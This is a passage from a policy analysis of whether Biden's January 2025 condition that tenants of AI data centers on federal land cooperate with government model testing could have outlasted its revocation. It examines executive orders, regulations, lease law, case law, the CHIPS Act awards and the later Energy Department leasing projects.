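The administration may have had no particular objection to the testing condition and revoked it along with provisions it disliked more. Or it may have seen testing as one of the "Federal regulatory burdens" that the July order promises to ease, and chosen to publicize other reasons. The fact sheet fits both explanations, because a one-page political summary would probably have left out a clause that few people had noticed.

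### Testing in the AI Action Plan

The administration released its AI Action Plan on the same day as the July order, and the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* presents both as parts of a policy to promote data centers. The plan also recommends that the testing institute lead evaluations of frontier models for national-security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers", with help from agencies that have expertise in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

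According to the plan, American models are the most capable, so their risks are a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have. The plan also recommends having the institute look for hidden backdoors in adversaries' models, hiring leading AI researchers into government, keeping the evaluations up to date and holding meetings on evaluation methods at least twice a year. This is strong evidence that opposition to government testing was not why the administration revoked the testing condition.

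The plan's part on infrastructure recommends opening federal land to data centers. The evaluations of frontier models appear in the part on international diplomacy and security, and the plan does not connect the two. A company could lease land without having its models tested, and cooperating with the institute would give it no advantage in getting land.

The plan's security proposals remained more closely tied to infrastructure than its testing proposals, which do not depend on where a model is trained or run. Immediately after the item on federal land, the plan calls for "security guardrails" to keep foreign adversaries' technology out of data centers and their power and telecommunications systems. It also recommends that the testing institute and other bodies write new standards for high-security data centers that the military and intelligence agencies would use. These proposals are narrower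 than Biden's lease terms, which would have required every tenant to protect its model weights.

The plan's version of testing is also weaker than the January 2025 lease term. It is a recommendation to agencies, and developers can decline to take part. Its main proposal for testing frontier models covers only national-security risks, while Biden's memorandum clause also covered "other significant risks". Neither the plan nor Biden's order specifies the timing of tests or the consequences of a bad result, but the order provided for a lease or MOU that could settle them, and the plan does not.

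The administration was willing to attach conditions to public benefits for other purposes. The plan would require institutions that receive federal research funding to use synthetic DNA suppliers that screen orders and customers, and would enforce this rule "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It would also limit federal contracts for large language models to developers whose systems are "objective", and steer some AI funding away from states with burdensome AI laws. However, it would remove "all extraneous policy requirements" from subsidies for chip factories.

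The plan does not explain why it would make DNA screening compulsory for grant recipients but leave model testing voluntary. Officials may have seen little need to bargain for access because OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements with the institute. They may also have worried that any extra requirement would slow the building of data centers, the main purpose of the July order.

### The October 2024 national security memorandum

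Biden also addressed testing in National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which he signed on October 24, 2024. It made the testing institute the government's main contact with companies for voluntary testing of frontier models before and after release. It also required the National Security Agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and gave the Energy Department a similar task for nuclear and radiological risks. These duties applied to agencies, and companies could refuse to take part.

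The January 2025 infrastructure order would have given parts of the memorandum some force over companies. Its national-security clause required tenants on federal sites to help advance the memorandum's objectives and to give the government access to models developed there, on terms consistent with the memorandum. Those requirements ended when the order was revoked in July.

The status of the memorandum itself, NSM-25, is less certain. Executive Order 14148 required the national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which ones to rescind. Executive Order 14179 and the July order do not mention NSM-25, but that does not prove it is still in effect, because a president can withdraw a national security memorandum without publishing the decision.

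The AI Action Plan made it less important for the institute whether Biden's memorandum, NSM-25, still applied. The plan does not cite NSM-25, but it gives the institute much the same job, working with developers who agree to take part and with agencies that know about weapons and cyberattacks. From July 2025, officials who wanted to test frontier models could point to a recommendation from their own administration.

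## Whether regulations, contracts or leases would have bound the next administration

No company had signed a lease containing the testing condition when Trump revoked the January 2025 infrastructure order, so the condition ended with the order. Biden's officials could have tried to put it in a form that was harder to undo. Under section 4(h)(v), tenants would have cooperated with the testing institute in evaluating their models. The question is whether that clause would have bound the next administration if it had taken effect before January 20, 2025, in one of four legal forms.

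| Form | How a new administration ends the duty | Rough time needed | Who could object in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president signs another order | A day | Almost nobody |
| Regulation on leasing federal land | The agency publishes a repeal with its reasons, or Congress disapproves the rule | Weeks, or a year or more if the agency has to take comments | Someone with a concrete injury from the repeal |
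| Lease term | Officials stop asking for tests, or amend the lease with the tenant | A day to stop asking, weeks or months to amend | The tenant, if officials change the lease without its consent |
| Statute | Congress passes a repeal and the president signs it | Months or years | Someone with a concrete injury, if officials ignore the statute before its repeal |

### Orders and regulations

A lawsuit is unlikely to stop a president from revoking an executive order. *Between Two Fires*, a political-science manuscript on how presidents change earlier orders, gives two reasons why executive orders are hard to challenge. Courts cannot review them under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules. Plaintiffs also have difficulty showing standing, meaning an injury of their own that a court could remedy.

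Repealing a regulation usually requires another round of public comments, which often takes a year or more. The agency must also answer the important comments and give good reasons for the repeal. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Insurance companies, which pay for crash injuries, had sued to keep the rule. Few people would have had a similar stake in a testing rule. Its repeal would have relieved AI developers of a burden, so they would have had little reason to sue. A member of the public would have needed to show more than a general worry about dangerous models to bring a case.

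A regulation about leases would also have been easier to repeal than most. Section 553(a)(2) of title 5 exempts matters relating to "public property, loans, grants, benefits, or contracts" from the notice-and-comment procedure. Unless another law or its own policies required comments, the Energy Department could have put a testing term in every AI data center lease by issuing a rule without first publishing a draft, even in the outgoing administration's last days in January 2025. The next administration could have used the same exemption to repeal the rule within weeks. It would only have had to explain the repeal well enough to survive a lawsuit, and probably nobody could have brought one.

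Congress could also have acted quickly. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, both houses can cancel a recent rule by simple majority if the president agrees, without the 60 votes usually needed to end Senate debate. Rules that reach Congress late in a session carry over to the next one, so a new majority can cancel much of what the old administration finished in its last months. Republicans canceled more than a dozen Biden-era rules this way in 2025. The exemption for public property does not apply to this act. After a cancellation, the agency may not issue a substantially similar rule unless a new law allows it. A hurried testing rule could therefore have left a future administration with less power to require testing than if Biden's officials had issued none.

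The Commerce Department published its AI diffusion rule as a finished regulation on January 15, 2025, and the next administration abandoned it within four months. The rule would have required licenses to export advanced AI chips to most of the world, capped what many countries could buy, and controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it. On May 13 the department announced that it would rescind the rule, with a formal notice to follow, and told its enforcement staff not to apply it in the meantime.

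The diffusion rule is an imperfect comparison for a testing rule, because a 2018 statute exempts export controls from notice and comment and from ordinary court review. Nvidia and other chip sellers had opposed the diffusion rule. Anthropic had supported a version of it, but supporters had no obvious way to sue to keep it. A leasing rule with a testing term would have had a similar procedural exemption, but a court could have reviewed the reasons for its repeal.

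### What the leasing statutes allow

A lease term needs a basis in the statute that authorizes the lease, and Biden's order made its ten terms subject to that limit. The July 2025 order, as published by the White House, cites three leasing statutes that Biden's officials could already use: 10 U.S.C. 2667 for military land, and 42 U.S.C. 7256 and 2201 for Energy Department land. Any power to require testing under these statutes therefore passed to Trump's secretaries.

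Section 2667 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code gives the clearest support for a testing term in a lease. It lets a secretary lease property that the military does not need for the time being, on terms that the secretary "considers will promote the national defense or to be in the public interest". A secretary could easily argue that checking whether a model helps people build weapons promotes the national defense. The tenant must pay at least fair market value, in cash or in kind. Payment in kind can include services "relating to activities that will occur on the leased property", so a secretary might even have set a price for a tenant's work on evaluations and counted it as part of the rent, though that would be a novel reading of the statute.

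The Energy Department's powers are more scattered. Section 7256 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code also allows lease terms that the secretary considers appropriate for national security or the public interest, but only for acquired land that the department does not need, at facilities it is closing or reconfiguring. A broader provision in the same section lets the secretary sign leases that help carry out the department's functions, but does not specify what terms they may contain. The department could have pointed to its nuclear security work to justify testing for nuclear risks. It would have had more difficulty justifying tests of a model's hacking skills under this provision alone.

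The weakest basis is section 2201, which Congress wrote for the old Atomic Energy Commission. It includes a power to lease property "as provided in this chapter" but does not specify any terms. For easements, such as those for power lines and pipelines, the same section lets the agency set whatever terms it thinks advisable and cancel an easement if the holder does not comply. A lawyer for a reluctant tenant could argue that Congress authorized conditions and penalties explicitly when it wanted them.

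These statutes probably allowed at least a testing term that dealt with national security, although none of them mentions AI models. Two of them leave the choice of lease terms largely to the secretary's judgment. A tenant might have objected that the order's clause went beyond the use of the land, especially for a model it had trained elsewhere and only stored at the site, but it would have had a weak case after signing the lease and taking the land.

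They also allow leases longer than a presidential term. A military lease may not exceed five years, and an Energy Department lease of surplus property may not exceed ten, unless the secretary finds that a longer arrangement would serve national security, national defense or the public interest. For the Energy Department, the longer arrangement is an option to renew. A 2022 law called for guidance on when military leases of more than 25 years are appropriate. Even a five-year lease signed in January 2025 would have run until January 2030, a year after Trump's term ends.

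A signed lease can also outlast the legal authority behind it. In 2008, Congress repealed a separate statute on leasing defense agencies' property but provided that the repeal would not affect "the validity or terms" of leases under it, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *10 U.S.C. Chapter 159*. By the same logic, revoking an executive order that directed officials to sign a lease would not by itself have released the tenant from any of its promises.

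### How contract law protects a tenant

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996) is the leading case on government contracts that conflict with later government policy. It arose from the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when hundreds of thrifts, banks that made mostly home loans, were failing. The federal fund that insured their deposits could not afford to repay all the depositors, so regulators encouraged healthier companies to take over failing thrifts.

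To make the takeovers attractive, regulators promised favorable accounting. If a buyer took over a thrift with $900 million in assets and $1 billion in debts, for example, it could list the missing $100 million as an asset called supervisory goodwill and count it toward the capital that regulators required it to hold. Congress forbade the practice in 1989. Regulators seized and liquidated two of the three companies in the case for having too little capital, and the third survived by raising private money. All three sued for breach of contract, and seven of the nine justices held the government liable.

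One of the government's two main defenses was the unmistakability doctrine, which holds that a contract limits the government's power to make law only if it does so in unmistakable terms. Four justices thought the doctrine did not apply because the companies were asking for money rather than an exemption from the 1989 law. In their view, the government had promised to cover the companies' losses if the rules changed, which left Congress free to change them. Three others, led by Justice Scalia, thought that almost any contract could be described that way. They applied the doctrine but ruled for the companies because they found the government's promise unmistakable.

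The other defense was the sovereign acts doctrine, under which the government is not liable as a contractor for "public and general" acts it takes as a lawmaker. The standard example is *Horowitz v. United States* (1925). A merchant had bought silk from the government, and a wartime railroad agency then stopped silk shipments by freight. The price fell before he received his goods, but the Court denied him compensation because the embargo applied to everyone. The defense failed in *Winstar* because changes in the rules on thrifts had been foreseeable and the agreements were meant to settle who would bear the cost of such a change. Three justices also thought the 1989 law was not general, because it had the substantial effect of getting the government out of its own bad bargains.

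Under *Winstar*, a company can therefore recover damages, but the government can still change policy. If Congress passed a law requiring every frontier developer to submit models for testing, a company on federal land would still have to comply. It could recover its losses only if its lease had put the risk of such a law on the government.

In many federal contracts, the government avoids even this liability through a termination clause. The usual clause in a purchase contract lets the government end the contract for its own convenience and pay for completed work and the reasonable costs of stopping, but not for the company's expected profits. The default for leases of military land is stricter. Under section 2667, the secretary must be able to revoke a lease at any time, unless the secretary finds that omitting this power would serve the national defense or the public interest. A developer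 planning to spend billions of dollars on a building and the developer's lenders would press hard for that finding.

If a lease has a revocation clause, officials could threaten to end it unless the tenant accepted safety testing, or whatever else they wanted. Without such a clause, the tenant is much safer because its land doesn't depend on the goodwill of each new secretary, but officials also can't make it accept terms that were missing when it signed.

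### A promise made to the government

The main reason to doubt that a lease would have made the testing condition last is that enforcing it would have been up to the government. The companies in *Winstar* sued because the government had broken its promises to them. In a testing clause, the tenant makes the promise, so the government would be the one to sue over a breach. If new officials never asked to see a model, the tenant would have kept its side of the lease and lost nothing.

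The wording of the January 2025 order would have made it especially easy to let testing lapse. Tenants only had to sign an MOU to facilitate evaluations, so testing would have depended on the institute proposing them. If the institute lacked staff or had other instructions, it could have left an MOU unused for years without anyone having to amend the lease or announce a change of policy.

Outsiders could not easily have sued to enforce the testing conditions. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Supreme Court did not let a county that ran public hospitals and clinics sue to enforce price limits in agreements between drug makers and the federal government. The limits existed to benefit such clinics. A citizen who hoped government testing of a model would make them safer would have had a weaker case, because nobody could say how much the testing benefited any one person.

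A reply to this argument is that officials may not simply give away what belongs to the government. The Constitution gives Congress the power to dispose of federal property, and the Supreme Court applied this to a contract right in *Royal Indemnity Co. v. United States* (1941). It held that a tax collector could not release a company from a bond without collecting the interest due, because Congress had not given him the authority to do so. Federal courts and the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, have applied the same principle to contract changes. An official who gives up a right the government already has normally needs to get something in return.

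This principle might have stopped a secretary from deleting a testing clause as a favor to a tenant. But the secretary could have accepted something other than a safety measure in return, such as slightly higher rent, an earlier construction date or some free computing power for a national laboratory, and reasonably said that the public was better off. It is hard to show that the government received too little when the right it gave up has no market price. The clause would have been harder to delete if the lease had counted evaluations as part of the rent, because dropping them would then have left some of the rent unpaid.

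The principle also does little about officials who leave the clause in place and never use it, because they have granted the tenant no release that a court could strike down.

A testing clause in a lease could still have helped a later administration. A president who took office in 2029 and wanted testing could have found the clause still in force, even if the previous administration had ignored it. If officials had released companies from the clause and received nothing in return, the new administration could have argued that the release was invalid. If the requirement had existed only in a revoked executive order, the new administration would have had to ask for testing from companies that already had their land and buildings, and so had much less reason to agree. A lease clause would thus have preserved the government's right to test more reliably than it would have ensured that testing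 took place.

### What happened to the chip awards

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 pays companies to build chip factories in the United States. The Biden administration signed many of the awards in its final months, with conditions that benefited the government. The awards were binding agreements with large companies, and the next administration inherited them, so they are the closest real comparison to a lease with a testing clause.

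Intel signed its agreement in November 2024. Fortune (2025) puts the company's total allocation at about $11 billion. On August 22, 2025, Intel announced that the government would instead invest $8.9 billion in its stock. That sum combined $5.7 billion in grants that the government had awarded but not yet paid with $3.2 billion already committed to Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the military. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said the government should get a stake in return for "money which was already committed".

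The two sides also rewrote the original agreement:

- The government dropped the project milestones that Intel had needed to meet to get paid, provided that Intel could show it had already spent $7.9 billion on eligible projects.
- It gave up its share of cash flow from projects that did better than expected.
- It removed some workforce requirements and most other restrictions, according to ChannelNews' *CHIPS Act Requirements for Intel Waived*.
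- Intel still had to deliver on Secure Enclave. It also still could not use the grant money for dividends or share buybacks, or expand freely in certain countries.

The limits on buybacks and on expansion in countries such as China are based on the CHIPS Act itself, so the Commerce Department could not have waived them by agreement. The department had devised the cash-flow sharing condition itself, and later dropped it. Intel's securities filing describes the original award as an "other transaction", a flexible agreement outside the usual contracting rules, and the new terms as an amendment to it. Both parties agreed to the change, so neither had a breach to sue over.

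It is difficult to say how freely Intel agreed. Intel had a contract for the grants, and under *Winstar* it might have won damages if the government had refused to pay what it owed. But two weeks earlier Trump had publicly called on its chief executive to resign, and a lawsuit would have taken years. In return for the stock, Intel got the remaining cash sooner and with fewer conditions.

Lutnick told senators in June 2025 that the department was renegotiating several awards, and pointed to the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC, which kept its $6.6 billion award and raised its planned US investment by $100 billion. In August the department took back about $7.4 billion meant for Natcast, a nonprofit that the previous administration had set up to run a national chip research center, arguing that creating Natcast had been illegal. A new administration that doubted an official's power to require testing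 could have made the same kind of argument about an MOU, but it would hardly have needed to, since it could just have stopped asking for tests.

The administration has continued to attach conditions to chip money. *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies* (Nazzaro, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commerce Department said it would give seven companies a combined $874 million and take a minority stake in each "as a condition for receiving the funds". Republican Senator Todd Young, who drafted the basis of the CHIPS Act, had objected to the Intel deal, arguing that the law was never meant to let the government take large stakes in companies.

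The Intel case supports the argument that a successor administration can trade away conditions that benefit the government, but it involves only one company, which was waiting for money. A data center tenant that had already built on its leased land would have needed less from the government, so officials would have had fewer ways to press it into a new bargain. They would not have needed pressure, however, to get the tenant to agree to drop testing.

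### Testing required by statute

A statute would have been harder to remove than any of the other forms, because 41 senators can usually block a repeal. It would also have applied regardless of a particular lease's terms. Members of Congress have since proposed several such laws.

Officials can still decline to enforce a statute. In 2024 Congress passed a law that effectively banned TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law on January 17, 2025, and the ban took effect two days later. On January 20 Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days. He then extended the delay several times, and the app kept operating while his administration arranged a sale.

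Courts rarely force agencies to enforce a law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the unapproved use of drugs for lethal injections. The Supreme Court held that an agency's refusal to enforce a law is presumed to be beyond judicial review, partly because agencies have to decide how to use limited staff and money. Courts would therefore have been unlikely to compel action under a testing law that merely authorized the institute to evaluate models or left penalties to an agency's discretion.

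Congress can reduce the problem by law, for instance by forbidding the Energy Department to sign a lease until the institute has certified that the applicant has an evaluation agreement. An official who skipped this step would be breaking the law rather than declining to enforce it, and a losing bidder that had met the requirement might have standing to sue. The institute would also have to do some work before any company could build. Such a law would still allow a very undemanding agreement.

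### How long executive orders usually last

In *Executive action that lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky (2024) examined nearly 6,500 executive orders issued from 1937 to January 2021. Excluding ceremonial orders, such as those that rename buildings, they found that 74 percent had never been revoked. An average order had an 11 percent chance of being revoked in the next presidential term. The January 2025 order was therefore unusual in lasting only six months, and its legal form alone does not explain why it was revoked so soon.

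The findings on politics come partly from Thrower (2017), *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, which used survival analysis on orders revoked between 1937 and 2013. This method estimated how an order's features and the changing political climate affected the risk that it would be revoked at a given time. Lowande and Poznansky used a simpler method that measured only whether a president revoked an order in the next full term. Revocation was about 4.5 percentage points more likely if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points more likely if the issuing president's party had also controlled Congress.

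These numbers warrant some caution. Lowande and Poznansky's supplement to *Executive Action that Lasts* reports correcting 65 orders in Thrower's data that listed the wrong president as the revoker. It also found that the estimated effect of most political factors could switch between positive and negative depending on the control variables. The effect of disagreement between the old and new presidents was the most consistent. A single order that Reagan signed in 1986 accounts for about 23 percent of revocations in the original data, and his White House described the orders it revoked as obsolete or inactive. Many revocations are therefore routine cleanup and are weak evidence about policy.

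Counting only revocations also misses orders that were amended or superseded. According to *Between Two Fires*, presidents later altered half of the orders issued from 1949 to 2013. They revoked 31 percent, amended 21 percent and superseded 9 percent, with some orders in more than one group. The manuscript also reports that, after changes of party, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's in 2009, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's after taking office in 2017. Trump revoked far more orders on the first day of his second term.

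What an order does also matters. Lowande and Poznansky separated orders that release, move or assign government assets, such as land or troops, from orders that set rules or start a process. Presidents eventually revoked 21 percent of the asset orders, compared with 30 percent of the others. Lowande and Poznansky argue that revoking an asset order achieves less because much of what it did is hard to reverse. In 2015, for example, Obama ordered the recall of some military equipment from local police. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but by then the military had turned much of the equipment into scrap.

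Under the study's rules, the January 2025 order would probably count as easy to reverse. Those rules did not treat an order as having lasting consequences if it only set up a procedure that might later lead to a sale of property, and Biden's order told officials to hold a competition but did not itself lease any land. Biden's successor also belonged to the other party. Republicans controlled both houses of Congress when Biden signed the order, which in the study is associated with a somewhat lower risk of revocation, but it was still revoked.

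The same distinction applies within a lease. Once a tenant has built a data center, a new president cannot easily return the land to its earlier state. Testing has to be repeated for each new model, so any later administration can stop it. *Persistent unilateral action*, which models mathematically how presidents' decisions last, adds a political reason for the difference. In the model, a policy tends to survive if it strengthens the interest groups that will later defend it. Leasing federal land benefits developers, power companies and builders, who can lobby the next president to continue. A testing condition in January 2025 had no comparable group of beneficiaries, and the companies that would have had to submit their models were the ones that wanted the land.

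## Private data centers on Energy Department and military land since 2025

The leasing program continued after Trump revoked the January 2025 infrastructure order. By August 2026 the Energy Department was working to complete leases for data center campuses in Ohio and Kentucky, and it was negotiating another in South Carolina. The prospective leaseholders build and run infrastructure for others, and none develops frontier models. A developer such as OpenAI would be their customer, which would make it harder for the government to use a lease condition to require testing of the developer's models.

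### From sixteen candidate sites to three projects

The program started with 16 possible sites that the Energy Department listed in April 2025. OpenAI answered the department's request for information with a letter on May 7, according to BIC Magazine's *Department of Energy announces plan for AI data center*. On July 24, a day after Trump signed the data center order, the department chose four sites for private development: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* cites that order as one of the reasons. The largest project is now at the Portsmouth site in Ohio, which was on the April list but not among the four.

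| Site | Developer | Planned data center | Power | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy, with OpenAI as its customer | 10 gigawatts, about 8 of them for computing | About 10 gigawatts of new plants, 9.2 of them gas | Groundbreaking in March 2026; department still completing the lease in August |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield for the data center, NextEra Energy for the power | 1.8 gigawatts | 2 gigawatts of gas, up to 2.6 of batteries | Partnership announced July 29, 2026; department still completing the lease in August |
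| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 gigawatt | About 2 gigawatts on site, gas first and nuclear later | Lease negotiations since July 2026 |
| Idaho National Laboratory | None named by October 2026 | No minimum size | Left to applicants; department prefers nuclear and geothermal | First applications were due in November 2025 |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | Left to applicants | New generation on the site or in the region | Department turned down the proposals for now, August 2026 |

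A gigawatt can power about 750,000 homes, according to an industry rule of thumb in ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). Even the smallest of the three active projects would be about as large as the biggest data center in Epoch AI's 2026 ranking.

The Energy Department opened the Idaho site first, in September 2025, and planned to choose developers by December 19. In *Can the Grid Keep Up With AI?*, Lyons-Burt (2026) found named partners at only two of the four sites in October 2026, and Idaho was not one of them. Hogan Lovells puts the land on offer at up to 100,000 acres, while RadWaste & Materials Monitor mentions nearly 44,000 acres that the local office had identified earlier.

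Federal land does not always give the government much to bargain with. In Idaho, the Energy Department offered developers little except the land and a promise of quick environmental reviews. Hogan Lovells' lawyers reported that developers could not use the department's electricity network or water rights and had to arrange their own fiber connections.

**Oak Ridge.** On September 30, 2025, the Energy Department asked for proposals for about 245 acres. Some of this land is next to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the rest includes the footprint of K-25, a mile-long wartime uranium plant, and the land around it. Because the footprint is part of a national historical park, the department expected any new building there to convey the scale of the old one.

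Companies submitted proposals for Oak Ridge by the December deadline, but the Energy Department later turned them down. A spokesman told Pounds that the department would focus on completing and signing the leases for Ohio and Paducah (*DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*). He gave no other reason and did not rule out future data centers at Oak Ridge.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, runs the data center competition at Savannah River. It asked for proposals in September 2025 and later extended the deadline from December 5 to January 9, 2026. On July 20, 2026, it chose Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate a lease in phases. World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) names DC BLOX, a data center company, as a partner but does not name an AI developer.

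NNSA (2026) cautioned that the selection was not a final lease award and that any agreement would be subject to "safety and security evaluations", among other approvals. The phrase appears in a sentence about permits for a former weapons site, so it probably refers to evaluations of the project and its surroundings rather than of AI models.

The Energy Department asked for offers to build a data center on its land in Paducah, Kentucky, in November 2025 and announced the winners in July 2026. Brookfield, an investment firm, would develop and operate the data center, and NextEra would build and own the power plant. In *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), the department puts the private investment at more than $100 billion and expects construction to finish in 2031. Tamborrino (2026), in *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in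 Kentucky*, gives 2032 and reports that only about 1.2 of the project's 1.8 gigawatts would go to computing. State regulators still had to approve the power supply agreement.

SB Energy, owned by Japan's SoftBank Group, announced its data center campus at the former Portsmouth uranium plant in Ohio on March 20, 2026, without a publicly committed customer. On August 17, OpenAI agreed to lease about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity there. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* describes a 20-year lease, but Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) describes a 10-year one. The first 800 megawatts should be available in 2028, but later phases depend on new power plants, transmission lines, permits and financing.

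It is unclear how much of the Ohio campus will be on federal land. The Department of Energy's *Special Report Details World's Largest AI Data Center at Portsmouth Site* (2026) places the data center on "leased land" at the department's site. According to Data Center Frontier, OpenAI says the project covers both private land and cleaned-up land that the department controls. But the federal permit record places the first two data center buildings in a 1,300-acre private area next to the department's site.

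The armed services have their own programs for leasing land to data center developers. In October 2025 the Air Force invited developers to propose data centers at five bases, including Edwards in California and Davis-Monthan in Arizona. The Army has sought developers for bases including Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The statute on military leases would be a stronger legal basis for a lease term requiring safety testing than the laws the Energy Department uses, but the July 2025 order does not direct the services to seek such a term.

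### Comparing the terms

The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), for Oak Ridge, gives the most detailed public view of the lease terms the department wanted. Its 79 pages cover the general requirements for a lease, the factors for choosing a winner and the clauses a tenant might have to accept. The request never led to a lease, but the department probably used similar terms elsewhere, since its *Request for Proposals* (2025) for Savannah River describes the purposes of the lease in almost the same words.

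The table compares the Oak Ridge request with the lease terms in Biden's order. The last column lists what is public about the three active projects. The department does not appear to have published their leases.

| Subject | January 2025 lease terms | Oak Ridge request | Ohio, Paducah and Savannah River |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Tenant signs an MOU with the testing institute and takes part in recurring national-security assessments | No mention in the lease requirements, selection factors or possible clauses | Unknown |
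| Security of model weights | Tenant follows government-chosen standards that cover weights | Tenant writes a plan for cyber, physical, supply-chain and other risks; no mention of weights | Unknown |
| Foreign investment | Tenant reports investors; secretaries can limit a person's involvement | Majority US ownership and control; disclosures and reviews for the life of the lease | Japanese-backed money for the Ohio gas plants; lease terms unknown |
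| Government access to models | Tenant offers access for national-security uses, on terms no worse than market rates | No mention; applicants may offer computing power | Unknown |
| Power costs | Tenant obtains enough new clean power and pays for it | Tenant pays for power and connections; no clean-power rule | Developers plan new plants, mostly gas; lease terms unknown |

The Oak Ridge request includes three of Biden's subjects in some form: security, foreign investment and power costs. It omits the terms on evaluating models and giving the government access to them. Because the request is detailed enough to include possible clauses on invasive plants and wildfire plans, this omission is fairly good evidence that the department did not consider testing a priority in September 2025.

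The final leases may still require safety testing. The Energy Department described the requirements in its request as "not an exhaustive list" and reserved the right to add any needed to comply with the law or its own policies. It also planned to negotiate many terms, and the request refers to a separate draft lease for the land beside the laboratory. For the sites in Ohio, Paducah and Savannah River, officials could have added a testing clause during negotiations, or the tenants could have offered one. Only the signed leases and any side agreements would show whether testing is required.

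The Energy Department stated that the lease was a real estate deal, not a purchase, so federal purchasing rules did not apply. Officials therefore could not rely on a standard contract clause to require safety testing and would have had to write a separate term. The department also cited the Atomic Energy Act as its authority to lease the land, and that law gives the weakest support for a testing condition.

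#### Security

The Department of Energy required each Oak Ridge applicant to propose its own security plan, rather than listing standards for tenants to follow, as Biden's order would have done. The two sides would refine the plan after selection "based on existing standards". A good plan would probably protect model weights, because their theft is one of the more obvious cyber risks at a data center. But an applicant could have written a plan that dealt mainly with fences, guards and the power supply.

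The department's enforcement powers were stronger than the drafting of the security terms. It could review security throughout the lease, require further measures if it found a risk, and end the lease if the tenant could not reduce a serious risk.

If the active leases contain similar language, a future administration might try to use it to require model testing. An official could argue that a model capable of helping with cyberattacks is among the "other security risks associated with the Project" and demand an evaluation to reduce that risk. The tenant could reasonably reply that the department meant to tailor the plan to the tenant's activities and "the security needs of the site", and that a model can endanger people far away without making the site less secure. A clause that mentions models would be a much stronger basis for requiring tests.

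#### Foreign investment

The rules on foreign influence were stricter than Biden's in some respects. His order required tenants to report on their investors, but Oak Ridge accepted only companies under majority American ownership and control. Tenants also had to update their disclosures within 15 business days of learning of a change. The department could exclude a person or company from the project or end the lease, and nobody could appeal its decision.

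Companies might also have had to give advance notice if an entity from a "foreign country of concern" would get physical or remote access to equipment on the site. This requirement comes close to protecting models, because someone with remote access to a server may be able to copy what is on it, but the notice would not show officials what a model can do.

The Ohio project suggests that these terms varied from site to site. Data Center Frontier's *SoftBank’s 10 GW Ohio Campus Marks a Turning Point for AI Infrastructure* reports $33.3 billion in Japanese-backed funding for the gas plants, tied to a US-Japan trade and investment agreement. If SoftBank holds most of SB Energy, the company would not have qualified at Oak Ridge. Japan is a close ally, so officials may have had good reasons to treat it differently. Still, the difference is a reason not to assume that the Oak Ridge request and the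 Ohio lease have the same terms.

#### Access to models and computing power

Applicants for Oak Ridge could discuss giving the department's researchers computing power, but did not have to. Such an offer might have counted toward the rent if the law allowed payment in kind. McDonald and colleagues describe a similar option in Idaho. However, the department could have accepted free use of a tenant's computers without getting access to a customer's models.

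The department would also have kept the right to enter the property at reasonable times. Inspectors could have used this right to check fences or fuel tanks, but they would have learned almost nothing about the AI models by looking at the servers.

#### Power costs

The Trump administration kept Biden's idea that data centers should pay for their own power but dropped the requirement that the power be clean. Oak Ridge tenants would have paid for electricity, connections and any upgrades to existing infrastructure. The department presents the Paducah and Savannah River projects as consistent with Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which companies cover the cost of the electricity their data centers need. Tamborrino calls the pledge nonbinding, so it legally resembles a voluntary testing agreement.

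Households have another protection against power costs, however. The utility AEP Ohio says the Ohio data center's customer will pay for the new transmission it needs, and state regulators must approve major parts of the power projects. Households notice higher electricity bills and complain to regulators and their representatives, but hardly anyone would notice if a company skipped a model evaluation. This difference may partly explain why officials of both parties have kept the payment rule while only one administration wanted testing in the lease.

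### When the tenant is a landlord

Biden's order placed its testing duties on companies that had contracts with the Energy Department. In the three active projects, those companies are builders, operators and investors. The department's selection criteria may have favored such companies. At Oak Ridge, the department gave the most weight to what the government would receive for the land and to the applicant's finances, followed by experience. The project plan, which included security, was among the least important factors. An investment firm can do well on these criteria without having developed a model.

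In Ohio, the department provides land to SB Energy, which builds, owns and operates the data center. SB Energy leases the computing capacity to OpenAI, which decides what models to train and run. OpenAI's customers use those models, and some may adapt them.

If the department had put the January 2025 testing term into its Ohio lease, SB Energy would have had to sign the MOU, but OpenAI would not have. If the institute had then asked to test an unreleased OpenAI model, SB Energy might have met its commitment to "facilitate" evaluations just by forwarding the request to OpenAI.

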